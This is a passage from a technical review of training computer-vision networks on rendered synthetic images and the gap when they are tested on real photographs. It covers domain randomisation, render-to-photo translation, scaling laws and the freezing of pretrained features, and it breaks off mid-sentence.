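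Newer work suggests that stereo networks can do well without a large pretrained model. *WAVE-Stereo* (2026) reports strong zero-shot results on real benchmarks without one. *TRUST-Stereo* (2026) trained on 1.4 million synthetic pairs and beat other fast stereo networks on all six measures it reports. Some of those networks had also trained on half a million real images with machine-made labels. However, its method includes a teacher network, which could also have passed on knowledge from photographs. *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) trains from scratch on synthetic pairs, then continues training on unlabelled real images.

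Besides making scenes more realistic, researchers can improve renders by tuning the program that builds the scenes automatically. In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?*, Yan, Raistrick and Deng (2025) varied such a program's settings and kept those that worked best on real benchmarks. A network trained only on the resulting dataset beat one trained on a mixture of widely used datasets and was competitive with one trained on the FoundationStereo renders.

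### Faces and people

Renders have worked well for training networks to analyze faces. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2021), Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues at Microsoft rendered 100,000 faces from a 3D face model and a large library of hair, clothing and skin textures. They used these renders to train networks to find landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, and to label each pixel as skin, hair, nose and so on. On real photographs, the networks were as accurate as those trained on real data.

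Human annotators and the 3D model define some features differently, such as where the jawline runs, so a prediction that is correct by the 3D model's definition can count as an error. For the comparison, Wood and colleagues trained a small additional network to convert from one definition to the other. The method therefore used some human labels, although the main networks learned from rendered faces.

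*DAViD* (Saleh and colleagues, 2025), also from Microsoft, extends the approach to whole people. Its networks estimate depth, surface direction and a person's outline. Saleh and colleagues report that the networks match the accuracy of much larger models on real images, with a fraction of the training compute. Both projects put a great deal of work into modelling a narrow subject, but most users of rendered data can't do that for every object in a street.

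### Street scenes

Two rendered datasets from 2016 made street scenes a standard test. For *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues extracted about 25,000 labelled frames from GTA V. Ros and colleagues built SYNTHIA from street images of a virtual city made in the Unity game engine. Both teams mainly showed that renders help when combined with photographs. In *Playing for Data*, a network trained on game frames and a third of a small real dataset beat one trained on the full real dataset alone.

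Networks trained without real street scenes did poorly on them. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Syn-to-Real Generalization*, trained networks of two sizes on the GTA V frames and tested them on Cityscapes. The networks scored 25.9 and 29.6 mIoU out of 100, depending on size, although both started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. A training method that kept the networks' features close to the ImageNet ones, while also spreading the features apart from one another, raised the scores to 35.3 and 38.9.

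Scores like these also depend heavily on training details. Chen and colleagues list the scores four papers reported for ordinary training on GTA V with the same mid-sized network, and those scores range from 22.2 to 32.5. A gain of a few points over another paper's baseline is therefore weak evidence about the renders.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (Wei et al., 2024) reached 78.4 mIoU on Cityscapes without training on any real street scenes. Its method adds a small number of trainable weights to a very large network pretrained on photographs and leaves the network itself almost unchanged. Most of the improvement since 2021 thus came with better starting networks and should not be credited to the renders.

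### Object classification

Classification gives the clearest evidence of failure. VisDA-17, a standard benchmark, has 152,000 renders of 3D models and 55,000 photographs, in 12 categories such as car and aeroplane. Chen and colleagues trained a network on the renders, starting from ImageNet weights, and it classified 49.3 per cent of the photographs correctly. Training only the final layer, with the ImageNet features frozen, gave 53.3 per cent, so ordinary training on the renders had made the features worse for photographs. Their own method reached 64.1 per cent.

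To see how this happens, they trained one copy of the network on VisDA-17's photographs and another on an equal number of renders, then compared the features each computed for new photographs. The features were spread out in the copy trained on photographs but bunched in a narrow range in the copy trained on renders. If photographs of a bus and a train produce nearly the same features, the final layer has little information to distinguish them. Chen and colleagues attribute the bunching to the lack of variety in the renders' textures and shapes.

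Tang and Jia removed the influence of photographs by starting from random weights. They used ten of the VisDA-17 categories and their own, more varied renders.

| Training images | New renders | Renders without background | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA-17 renders | 17.4% | 20.3% | 33.1% |
| Tang and Jia's renders, fixed set of 120,000 | 94.9% | 95.3% | 42.2% |
| Tang and Jia's renders, never repeated | 96.3% | 96.5% | 42.8% |

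(The network trained on VisDA-17 renders does so badly on the new renders in the first two test columns because they come from Tang and Jia's script.) The high score without backgrounds shows that the network had learned the objects themselves, but it still failed on most photographs. More renders didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, Tang and Jia kept doubling the training set until it reached 12.8 million images. Accuracy on new renders became almost perfect, but accuracy on photographs barely improved over the last few doublings.

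Neither paper gives the score of a matching network trained on photographs, so neither measures the sim-to-real gap directly. The toy experiment by Schlachter and colleagues includes that comparison, and the network trained on the best unaltered renders scored 20 points lower than the one trained on photographs. Tang and Jia also made a harder successor to VisDA-17 called S2RDA, with more categories, more realistic renders and photographs from more varied sources. A developer who needs to recognise everyday objects today would normally start with a network pretrained on photographs. The from-scratch results are useful mainly for showing how little a network learns from renders alone about what real objects look like.

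### The German Aerospace Center study

The largest systematic test is in a doctoral thesis from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images* (Rüter, 2026). Rüter trained more than 1,700 variants of recognition networks on images from game engines and tested them on photographs. The three tasks were detecting the drogue, a basket at the end of the hose used for refuelling aircraft in flight, labelling each pixel in images from a low-flying drone, and doing the same for KITTI's street scenes. Rüter didn't train the networks on real images from these tasks, but every network started with weights pretrained on general collections of photographs, and Rüter used real validation images to choose when to stop training.

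In drogue detection, a network trained on renders scored 78.1, or 82.6 with artificial motion blur, while the same network trained on 414 real images scored 64.3. The score is like AP50 but stricter, because it averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The renders showed the drogue in every position, including partly outside the frame, where the network trained on real images often missed it. However, the renders included only a crude model of the aircraft's fuel probe, and the networks trained on them sometimes mistook the real probe for a drogue.

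The real training set was small and came from a single refuelling approach, and Rüter used training settings that had worked well for the renders. The result therefore doesn't show that rendered images of drogues train a network better than the same number of real ones. But safety rules and cost often limit aviation projects to a few hundred real images, so the comparison is realistic for that field.

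On the drone images, training on real data worked clearly better than training on renders. Rüter trained one network on 1,569 renders of an invented village and another on 652 photographs of the real region. The table gives the intersection over union for each class, out of 100. For the middle column, Rüter also randomly increased local contrast during training, which helped this network more than any other image change tested.

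| Class | Renders | Renders with contrast changes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 60.9 | 61.9 | 78.4 |
| Car | 22.0 | 25.4 | 35.2 |
| Greenery | 76.2 | 75.1 | 86.9 |
| Person | 38.0 | 43.2 | 58.4 |
| Road | 25.0 | 30.1 | 56.1 |
| Background | 74.8 | 74.1 | 86.8 |
| Mean | 49.5 | 51.6 | 67.0 |

Some of the 17.5-point gap comes from the test. The real training and test images show the same region, often from nearly the same viewpoint, so the network trained on photographs could partly memorise the place. Human annotators also needed about 45 minutes per image and often drew rough outlines around groups of buildings. A network trained on photographs learns to copy those outlines, while one trained on exact labels loses points for drawing finer ones. Wood and colleagues had to correct the same kind of mismatch for faces.

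For street scenes, Rüter trained on Virtual KITTI 2, a newer version of the rendered imitation of KITTI. The best network without image changes scored 61.2 mIoU on real KITTI images. Rüter merged the classes into seven, so this score can't be compared with the 19-class Cityscapes scores. The study also has no matching network trained on real street scenes.

Rüter also compared network designs. A typical recognition network has a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a second part that turns those features into boxes or pixel labels. Rüter measured how far each network's score dropped from new renders to photographs. Rüter calls this drop the sim-to-real gap, though the measure doesn't use a network trained on real images as a reference. Among the best networks for each backbone, the drop ranged from 0.7 to 18.0 points for drogues, 3.6 to 18.7 for street scenes and 19.2 to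 47.0 for drone images. Changing the second part made much less difference.

Newer backbones weren't reliably better. ResNet, a design from 2015, scored highest on drogues and drone images, while Swin, a newer transformer, scored highest on street scenes. A small drop doesn't always mean a good network, either. MobileNetV3, the small network with the 0.7-point drop, scored 77.2 on real drogues, compared with 80.9 for ResNet.

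Small differences between scores in Rüter's study may not be reliable. The tables show the run that did best on the test photographs, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. Repeating a run could also change the result noticeably. The same network with the same settings scored 46.2 on the drone images in one experiment and 49.5 in another, where the score was the best of three runs. That 3.3-point difference is larger than the 2.1-point gain from the contrast changes.

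The results for simple image changes, called augmentations, are more convincing because they cover several networks. Rüter tried 25 augmentations one at a time. Only two, both of which alter colour, raised the median score on all three tasks. One shifts the red, green and blue channels, and the other varies brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The better of the two raised the median by about 6 per cent of its original value on each labelling task and by 1.8 per cent on drogues. Blur helped with drogues, which move quickly, but most kinds of blur lowered scores on the drone images. Applying all 25 together, each with a probability of one half, lowered the median on every task, including by 17 per cent for street scenes.

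### Video recognition

Video is a useful test because an action can be recognisable from its motion or its surroundings. A single frame of someone standing in a pool is enough to guess that they are swimming, but telling one dive from another requires following the movement. In *How Transferable are Video Representations Based on Synthetic Data?* (2022), Kim and colleagues pretrained networks on rendered clips of people, adapted them to real action datasets, and compared the results with pretraining on real video.

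On datasets where objects and background reveal little about the action, networks pretrained on renders did about as well as those pretrained on real clips, and sometimes better. Pretraining on real clips had a clear advantage where the setting helps to identify the action. Kim and colleagues concluded that the networks learned motion well from the rendered clips but learned context poorly. Since the networks also learned from real clips in the second stage, these results don't measure how well render-only training works.

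In *SynMulti*, Rahman, Liao and Sigal (2026) fine-tuned InternVideo2.5, a model already pretrained on real video, on about 5,000 clips that were AI-generated rather than rendered. To make the clips, they started with photographs, used a language model to write what might happen next, and animated the scenes with the video generator Wan2.2.

After fine-tuning, the model's average error in counting objects fell from 0.97 to 0.76 on LV-VIS, a set of real videos, but rose from 0.39 to 0.68 on YouTube-VIS, another real set. Rahman and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate model that outlines objects. Its mean score on COCO images rose from 47.1 to 52.4, but it improved on 36 classes and got worse on 26. Fine-tuning on 2,000 clips instead of 5,000 gave no improvement.

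Unreliable labels are one possible reason. In one of the paper's examples, the object count for a clip lists three trains, while the answer to a question about the same clip gives one. Rahman and colleagues compare the fine-tuned models only with the original ones, so the study doesn't show how training on the clips compares with training on the same amount of labelled real video.

### Does geometry transfer better than recognition?

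The results so far suggest that geometry and motion transfer from renders to photographs better than object categories do. One reason is that a stereo network matches points between two images taken at the same moment. If a car's paint looks like plastic, it looks like plastic in both, and the match is still correct. A classifier has only one image and has to compare it with what it learned about cars in training, so unrealistic paint matters more. This fits Mayer and colleagues' finding that realistic lighting hardly mattered for optical flow, and Rüter's finding that random colour changes help recognition.

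The other reason is that real training images for geometry are scarce and poorly labeled. Wen and colleagues note that KITTI provides only hundreds of training pairs. A larger driving set has 180,000 pairs, but its depth comes from a laser scanner, which measures only some of the pixels. *Boosting Zero-shot Stereo Matching using Large-scale Mixed Images Sources in the Real World* (2025) also identifies the shortage of real labels as a central problem for stereo. For object categories, by contrast, anyone can use ImageNet. Rendered data may therefore look better for geometry partly because the real data it is compared with is worse.

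Several results don't fit a simple division between geometry and recognition. Renders matched or beat real data in recognition tasks with both faces and drogues. In Liu and colleagues' car-detection tests, one rendered set came within a few points of real datasets from other cameras. Stereo is a geometry task, but stereo networks still have trouble with glass. Wen and colleagues list the small number of transparent objects in their renders as a limitation, and *Lite Any Stereo V2* reports that another synthetic set has wrong labels for such objects.

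A better explanation for these cases is how much of the variation in real images the renders cover. A drogue against the sky varies little, and a skilled team can model most of the variation in a face. A village seen from a drone contains far more variation than anyone modelled, as do cars across all photographs. Stereo matching needs less coverage because a network can match a surface without identifying it. But these studies also differ in their networks, starting weights and amount of real data. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train for depth and for object labels on the same renders, and compare each with training on an equal number of well-labelled photographs.

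## What narrows the gap?

If a network fails on photographs because its training renders lack the variation found in photographs, the obvious remedy is to add that variation. Developers can randomise the scenes, which takes little effort but makes them look strange. They can build better materials and lighting, or have a generative model repaint finished renders to look like real footage. They can add some labelled photographs to the training set.

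### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means varying textures, lights, objects and camera positions so widely that real images fall within the range the network has trained on. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to a 1997 proposal by Jakobi about robot controllers that evolve in simulation. Jakobi suggested completely randomising everything in the simulator that has no basis in reality, and slightly randomising the rest. Relying on the simulator's quirks then gives a controller no advantage.

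Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to images. They reasoned that if the simulator varies enough, the real world may look to the network like one more variation. They trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with unrealistic random textures, without pretraining on photographs. On real images it was accurate to 1.5 centimetres, even with clutter and partly hidden objects, and a robot used it to grasp objects. The objects were simple shapes on a table, so there was little content for the renders to leave out.

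Street photographs are harder. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) trained car detectors on scenes that look nothing like a street. Their script places up to 14 cars, chosen from 36 downloaded models, at random positions and angles. It adds cones, spheres, trees and other "flying distractors", which the detector has to learn to ignore. It applies random textures, adds between 1 and 12 point lights, picks a camera angle, and pastes the result over a background photograph. A car can end up floating in mid-air, textured with a photograph from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The system produced 30 labelled images a second.

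They compared detectors trained on 100,000 of these images with detectors trained on 2,500 images from Virtual KITTI, which imitates the test streets. The table gives the AP50 of three detector designs on 500 real KITTI images.

| Detector | Trained on random scenes | Trained on Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 |

The random scenes were clearly better for two detectors and slightly worse for the strongest one. The scores are probably inflated, because Tremblay and colleagues counted only cars that were reasonably large and almost entirely within the frame, and they reported the best score reached on the test images during training. All three detectors also started with ImageNet weights.

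A smaller experiment tested which kinds of variation mattered by removing them one at a time. The full method scored 73.7. With fixed lighting the score fell to 67.6, and without random textures on the cars it fell to 69.0. Using 4,000 textures instead of 8,000 gave 71.5, so adding textures beyond 4,000 still helped. Removing the distractors lowered the score by only about 1 per cent.

Training on random scenes worked least well for the cars that were hardest to find. When the detectors had to find nearly all the cars, those trained this way made more false detections than those trained on Virtual KITTI. Tremblay and colleagues suspect this is because random scenes lack the context of real ones. Real parked cars stand in rows along a road, which can help a detector recognise one that is barely visible.

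A newer variant keeps the randomness within physically plausible limits. Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) call this guided domain randomisation in *SynthRender and I-AsSET* and use it to detect 32 kinds of industrial part, such as screws, washers and pneumatic connectors. For each scene, their script chooses a background and a supporting surface, and places the camera at a distance the real set-up allows. It then drops the parts under simulated gravity until they come to rest. Three lights with random tints share a total brightness of E = E_max·u^γ, where u rises from 0 to 1 over the series of scenes. With γ = 2, half the scenes get less than a quarter of the maximum brightness. An even spread of brightness would produce more overexposed images, which industrial cameras normally avoid.

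Detectors were trained on 4,000 renders, with a fifth set aside for validation, and tested on 508 photographs containing 19,672 labelled parts. Adding gravity to a basic script raised the score more than random light colours and the brightness rule combined. Removing gravity from the full script also lowered the score the most. The full script reached an mAP@50 of 95.1 with random materials and 92.5 with materials made by hand to match the real parts. Each figure is an average of six training runs, and the difference is much larger than the variation between runs.

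Random materials force the detector to rely on shape, which helps with some parts and hurts with others. The detector mixed up steel balls and similar-looking screws less often, because it could no longer rely on simulated reflections that differ from real ones. But it more often confused O-rings with washers, which are made of different materials but can have similar outlines. Araya-Martinez and colleagues therefore recommend handmade materials when lighting is controlled and the material helps to identify the part. Parts that differ only in size remained a problem with either kind of material. In 51 photographs, each showing one such part alone, the detector trained with random materials named the right part 41 times. Guessing between two sizes would be right about half the time.

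### More realistic rendering

Gravity and random materials both raised the score, although gravity makes a scene more realistic and random materials make it less so. Whether realism is worth adding seems to depend on which part of the image it improves and whether the task uses that part.

Realistic surfaces can even be harmful. Araya-Martinez and colleagues also made 3D models by scanning the real parts from many angles. Detectors trained on these models scored 86.6 with the scanned surfaces and 92.8 when random materials replaced them. This is probably because a scan records the room's light and shadows as part of the object's surface, and they remain when the renderer adds its own lighting. Replacing random backgrounds with a 3D scan of the test environment made almost no difference, changing the score from 92.5 to 92.1.

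Higher-quality renders help more when a task depends on fine visual detail. *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) trained networks to estimate an object's position and orientation, and found that a small number of high-quality renders worked better than a large number of low-quality ones. It also found that random textures and distractors were important even with high-quality renders.

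Another robotics experiment supports the same conclusion. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) compared textures from a high-quality library with textures generated by a simple program for training a network to locate a cube. The library textures gave much smaller errors on real images, but they were also more varied, so the comparison doesn't show whether quality or variety was responsible. For the cube's colour, small random shifts around the real colour worked best. This fits Jakobi's advice, since the simulator can get the cube's colour right.

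The earlier tests by Schlachter and colleagues and by Mayer and colleagues suggest that moderate lighting quality brings most of the benefit for recognition, and that optical flow needs even less. Carlson and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which more photorealistic training images improved results on real data across several tasks, but note that it remained unclear which features of real images were responsible.

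Developers often have to choose between better renders and more renders, because both use the same computing time. In several experiments described below, extra images stopped helping after a few thousand or a few tens of thousands. Past that point, the time is probably better spent on improving the lighting or adding new objects. Developers also have to consider artists' time. Random materials need very little of it, so the result from Araya-Martinez and colleagues is encouraging for small teams.

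Realism and randomisation can also work together. *Stillleben* (2020) describes an earlier system for estimating object poses that learned from a mixture of crude randomised images and high-quality renders. The system outperformed PoseCNN, a network trained on real images, although the two also differed in design. In *Photo-realistic Neural Domain Randomization* (2022), Zakharov, Ambruș and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a ray tracer, with separate networks for materials, lighting and the final image. These networks can randomly change a scene's lighting and materials much faster than ray tracing, while keeping the result realistic. Zakharov and colleagues report significantly better transfer to real images than earlier methods.

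### Render-to-photo translation

Developers can use a learned model to make a renderer's output look photographic instead of improving the renderer itself. The labels still come from the original scene. *NeuralSRender* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to driving videos using Wan2.2, a pretrained video diffusion model.

Lu and colleagues' method starts from five G-buffers that the simulator supplies for every frame, not from the finished render. The G-buffers record base colour, depth, surface direction, and how metallic and how rough each surface is. Wan2.2's compression network turns each of these sequences into a latent. A small added network, the projector, merges the five latents with the noisy video latent and passes the result to the denoising network. A text prompt sets the weather and time of day. Lu and colleagues keep the denoising network's own weights fixed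 and adjust its behaviour with LoRA modules, which are small sets of trainable weights. Everything they added is 1.45 per cent of the original model's size.

Lu and colleagues train in two stages because rendered clips have exact G-buffers but look artificial, while for real clips another model has to estimate the G-buffers, which introduces errors. In the first stage, they train the projector and one set of LoRA modules on 1,795 clips from a city built in Unreal Engine. The model learns how G-buffers relate to a picture, but its output still looks rendered. In the second stage, they freeze the projector and the first LoRA modules, then train a second set on 5,819 real driving clips. The model learns the look of real footage, and the errors in the estimated G-buffers can't affect the projector because it is frozen.

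Freezing the projector in the second stage clearly improved the results. The full method had an FVD of 600 on scenes from the CARLA simulator, compared with 730 when the projector kept training and 653 when the model trained on both kinds of video at once. Training on both at once also caused visible mistakes, such as generating the front of a car where its rear should be.

Lu and colleagues then trained a detector and a pixel-labelling network on either raw CARLA video or translated versions of the same scenes. They tested the networks on real street photographs without fine-tuning.

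| Training video | AP50 on nuImages | mIoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw renders | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| Translated from base colour only | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| Translated from depth only | 30.9 | 37.4 |
| Translated from edges only | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| Translated from all five G-buffers | 40.6 | 40.8 |

Full translation improved both scores. Translation from depth alone improved labelling but made detection worse than training on raw renders. Depth maps represent distant parts of a street poorly and contain no colours or road markings, so the generator has to fill in more detail. As a result, some objects may have looked wrong or not matched their boxes, which would harm the detection of individual objects more than the labelling of large areas such as road and sky.

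The experiment has no detector trained on real street images, so it doesn't show how much of the sim-to-real gap translation closed. The resulting mIoU is far below the 78.4 that Wei and colleagues reached with a very large pretrained network. The translated videos aren't purely synthetic, because the translator learned from thousands of real driving clips. A fairer baseline would let the recognition networks use those clips in some way too.

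A translator can also change what a scene contains, while the labels stay the same. If a red traffic light turns green, the label "red" is wrong, and a network trained on the clip learns the mistake. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Synthetic Video Realism Enhancement via Structure-Aware Denoising*, ran two existing video models, VACE and Cosmos-Transfer1, on CARLA scenes. The models often gave traffic lights the wrong colour and garbled road signs.

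Their own method reduces these errors without further training. It runs Cosmos-Transfer1's denoising process backwards on the rendered clip to find the noise that would reproduce it. It then denoises from that noise with a prompt for realistic footage, so the original colours and layout carry over. Maps of depth, edges and object outlines guide both steps. The method scored 0.550 on a measure of how closely traffic lights and signs resemble the originals, compared with 0.529 for Cosmos-Transfer1 used normally. GPT-4o, the AI model used as a judge, rated the two methods' results about equally realistic.

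Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of classifier-free guidance, which controls how strongly the model follows the prompt for realism. Stronger guidance made the output more realistic but less accurate. GPT-4o preferred the output at a setting of 3 to that at the standard setting of 7 in 31.9 per cent of comparisons, and the output at 11 in 57.8 per cent. Between settings 3 and 11, the resemblance of lights and signs fell from 0.562 to 0.526. They left testing whether the translated videos improve training to future work.

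People are harder to translate than cars, because viewers notice small changes in a face. In *RealMaster*, Cohen-Bar, Sobol and colleagues (2026) translated scenes with characters from GTA V. No filmed copies of game scenes exist to train on, so they made their own pairs of game and photorealistic clips. An image editor made the first and last frames of each clip photorealistic, and VACE generated the frames in between, guided by the edges in the game footage. They then checked whether the faces still matched and discarded about 60 per cent of the clips, leaving 1,216. They used these pairs to train LoRA modules for Wan2.2, which can then translate new clips directly.

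In 675 comparisons by 45 people, participants preferred RealMaster to three other video-editing models 73 per cent of the time for realism and 89 per cent for faithfulness to the original. However, RealMaster barely changes small, distant objects, and fast movement causes visible errors. It also keeps the game's animation, so a character who walks stiffly in the game still walks stiffly in the translated video. Cohen-Bar and colleagues didn't test whether the output is useful for training recognition networks.

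All three methods depend on a generator already trained on real video. For recognition, that is a reasonable way to bring in knowledge of how the world looks. It is more of a problem when training a new video generator on the translated clips, because the new model would learn geometry and motion from the renderer but appearance from an older generator, including that generator's mistakes.

### Adding real images

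A few labelled photographs can help a lot when the renders already show the right objects. Araya-Martinez and colleagues added one to ten photographs to their 4,000 renders. The table gives the mAP@50 on real images.

| Real images added | Random materials | Handmade materials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 92.5 |
| 1 | 97.1 | 95.9 |
| 3 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 98.8 | 98.7 |

When ten photographs were added to training images rendered with random materials, they closed about three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score. They also made the choice of materials almost irrelevant, so a few photographs can make up for a weaker rendering script. The task may be harder than these results suggest, because ten photographs would provide several hundred labelled examples if they are similar to the test photographs, which contain 39 labelled parts on average.

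Renders contribute less when more real photographs are available. When Tremblay and colleagues fine-tuned their best detector on 6,000 real KITTI images, its AP50 rose from 78.1 to 98.5. The same detector trained only on the real images scored about 2 points lower. That difference still matters in a system that is already accurate, because it is more than half of the remaining gap to a perfect score. After fine-tuning, the detector first trained on random scenes also scored about 1.6 points higher than the one first trained on Virtual KITTI. The real images probably supplied the street layouts that had been Virtual KITTI's advantage.

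When photographs are scarce, training on renders alone can work better than training on the photographs. In the cube experiment, the network trained only on randomised renders located the cube more accurately than one trained on 750 real images, and it was more robust to changes in the scene's appearance. Rüter's results with refuelling drogues were similar. A reasonable plan is therefore to render first, then label a small number of photographs taken where the system will operate.

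### Would more renders be enough?

In most experiments, making more renders instead of adding photographs soon stops helping. The detector that Tremblay and colleagues trained on random scenes stopped improving at about 10,000 images when it started from ImageNet weights, and at about 50,000 when it started from random weights. For Araya-Martinez and colleagues, the last increase in the training set, to 3,200 images, raised the score only from 94.9 to 95.1. Tang and Jia's classifier also levelled off.

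Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, found a formula for this pattern. They pretrained networks on n rendered images, fine-tuned them on a fixed set of real ones, and measured the error on real test images. It closely followed

error ≈ D·n^(−α) + C.

The first term shrinks as the number of renders grows, and α sets how quickly. The second term, C, is the "transfer gap", the error that would remain after pretraining on unlimited renders. If a task requires 90 per cent accuracy and C is 0.15, no number of renders will be enough.

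They also worked out how the number of real images, s, enters the formula. Without pretraining, the error falls as a power of s. With enough real images it heads towards zero, however many renders came first. But when s is fixed and n grows, the error levels off. A product of two factors fits all three observations:

error ≈ δ·(γ + n^(−α))·s^(−β).

For a fixed s, this reduces to the first formula, with D = δ·s^(−β) and C = γ·D. Because the factors multiply, more real images reduce the whole error, including the part that renders can't remove. Mikami and colleagues also derived an upper bound of the same form for a simple two-layer network, assuming that fine-tuning updates the entire network. In earlier theories, part of the network stays frozen and the two effects add, so errors from pretraining remain however many real images are used for fine-tuning.

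In one experiment, they pretrained a ResNet-50 to recognise objects in rendered rooms and then fine-tuned it on between 2 and 64 per cent of ImageNet. The best fit was α = 0.544, β = 0.322, γ = 0.478 and δ = 41.8. Suppose a developer has 2 per cent of ImageNet, or about 25,600 photographs. Then D = 41.8 × 25,600^(−0.322) ≈ 1.59 and C = 0.478 × 1.59 ≈ 0.76. The formula gives these errors:

| Rendered images | Error that more renders could remove | Total error |
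|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 points | 79.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 77.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 76.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 76.1% |

Each tenfold increase in renders divides the removable error by about 3.5. After roughly 11,000 renders, any number of additional ones would lower the error by less than one percentage point. Doubling the photographs to 51,200 would multiply the total error by 2^(−0.322), or 0.80. With 10,000 renders, that would lower it from 77.1 to 61.7 per cent. Labelling 25,600 more photographs would therefore lower the error about 15 times as much as rendering 990,000 more images.

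The floor is high here partly because the renders match the task poorly. They show a small collection of objects lying in a room, while ImageNet has a thousand categories, including many kinds of animal. The floor should be much lower for a manufacturer that renders the exact parts it wants to detect, as the industrial results suggest.

Developers can lower the floor, C, by using a larger network or by changing the scenes. In tests by Mikami and colleagues, C fell when images contained several objects instead of one, and when lights and backgrounds varied at random. With more varied scenes, the error also fell more slowly as renders were added, so it takes more images to get the full benefit.

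Textured objects were the exception, as they raised the floor. This seems to contradict Tremblay and colleagues, who found that textures helped, but the two experiments used textures differently. For Mikami and colleagues, each object always had its own texture, so a network could recognise it by its pattern and ignore its shape. Random textures remove that shortcut. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the textured set also contained about three times as many objects.)

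Mikami and colleagues tested the law on up to 1.28 million renders, but only with ResNets and a few recognition tasks. The law describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly apply to networks that never train on real images. In most of their experiments, they couldn't reliably estimate D and α separately from the data, so they used the same D throughout.

The formula is still useful for deciding whether a large rendering job is worthwhile. Mikami and colleagues used seven training sets, doubling from 1,000 to 64,000 images, and fitted the curve to the results. A developer can do the same and compare C with the maximum acceptable error. If C is too high, the developer can change the scenes, use a larger network or label more photographs.

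## Why does pretraining on real images change the result?

To recognise a bus, a network needs features that respond to wheels, windows and painted panels in any light, and a rule that uses those features to identify a bus. A network that starts from random weights has to learn both from its training images. If those images are renders, its features fit rendered wheels and paint, and may respond poorly to real wheels and paint. A network pretrained on photographs already has features that work on photographs, so it only needs to learn the rule from the renders. This may be why Tremblay and colleagues' detector needed far fewer random scenes when it started with ImageNet weights.

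Training on renders can also undo this advantage. It adjusts every weight the developer hasn't frozen, and the loss measures only performance on renders, so a change that improves results on renders but worsens them on photographs isn't penalized. Over many steps, the network can lose the features that made pretraining useful, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

### Freezing the feature extractor

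The simplest way to protect pretrained features is to freeze the weights. In *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning*, Lepetit, Hinterstoisser and colleagues (2017) built object detectors on two frozen feature extractors, or backbones, pretrained on ImageNet. They trained only the remaining layers, using renders of ten objects, including toys and household items. They rendered each object with simple shading and a little blur and noise, and placed it over a photograph of a cluttered scene.

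They tested the detectors on real images from two cameras. For comparison, they also trained detectors on about 20,000 real images from each camera. The table gives the AP50.

| Camera and feature extractor | Renders, extractor also trained | Renders, extractor frozen | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackfly, Inception-ResNet | 53.7 | 97.1 | 98.7 |
| Blackfly, ResNet-101 | 41.0 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
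| Xtion, Inception-ResNet | 0.0 | 94.8 | 98.3 |
| Xtion, ResNet-101 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 98.8 |

Freezing brought three of the four detectors within four points of the ones trained on real images, but the fourth stayed far behind.

Lepetit and colleagues also unfroze the extractor late in training on renders, after 1.2 million steps, when the rest of the detector had nearly stopped improving. With Inception-ResNet, this lowered the score from 97.1 to 93.6 on the Blackfly camera and from 94.8 to 11.4 on the Xtion.

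To see why, they made 1,000 pairs of images, each consisting of a photograph of an object and the same photograph with a render of the object drawn over it in the same position. The frozen extractor usually gave the two images similar features. After fine-tuning on renders, the features were further apart. This supports the idea that a pretrained extractor represents a render and the real object in much the same way, and that training on renders weakens this similarity.

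The detectors still learned from real images through the background photographs. When Lepetit and colleagues used plain coloured backgrounds instead, the results were poor.

*Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022) found the opposite about freezing. Its detectors were pretrained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, then trained on heavily randomised renders. Retraining every layer gave the best score, and training only the final detection layers gave the worst, at least five AP points below the rest. Randomised renders may do less damage to an extractor than renders that all look alike, but the two studies also differ in their objects, networks and training settings. In any case, a frozen extractor can't learn any new features that the task needs.

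### Penalising forgetting

A compromise is to let the features change but penalise changes that erase what the network learned in pretraining. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) developed such a method, ASG, in *Automated Synthetic-to-Real Generalization*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network on the VisDA-17 renders, then tested it on VisDA-17 photographs and, to measure how much it had forgotten, on its original ImageNet task. The learning rate in the table sets the size of each weight update.

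| Training on renders | Accuracy on VisDA-17 photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| High learning rate for all layers | 28.2% | 0.8% |
| Low rate for the feature extractor | 49.3% | 33.1% |
| Feature extractor frozen | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| High rate, with the penalty | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Low rate, with the penalty | 60.2% | 76.5% |
| Full ASG method | 61.1% | 76.7% |

With the high learning rate and no penalty, the network lost almost all of its ImageNet accuracy and also recognised the fewest VisDA-17 photographs. The frozen extractor kept all of its ImageNet accuracy but still scored about seven points lower on VisDA-17 than the network whose weights could change under the penalty, so keeping that accuracy wasn't enough by itself.

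To compute the penalty, Chen and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original network. Each render passes through both the copy and the network in training, and both produce probabilities for the ImageNet classes. The total loss is

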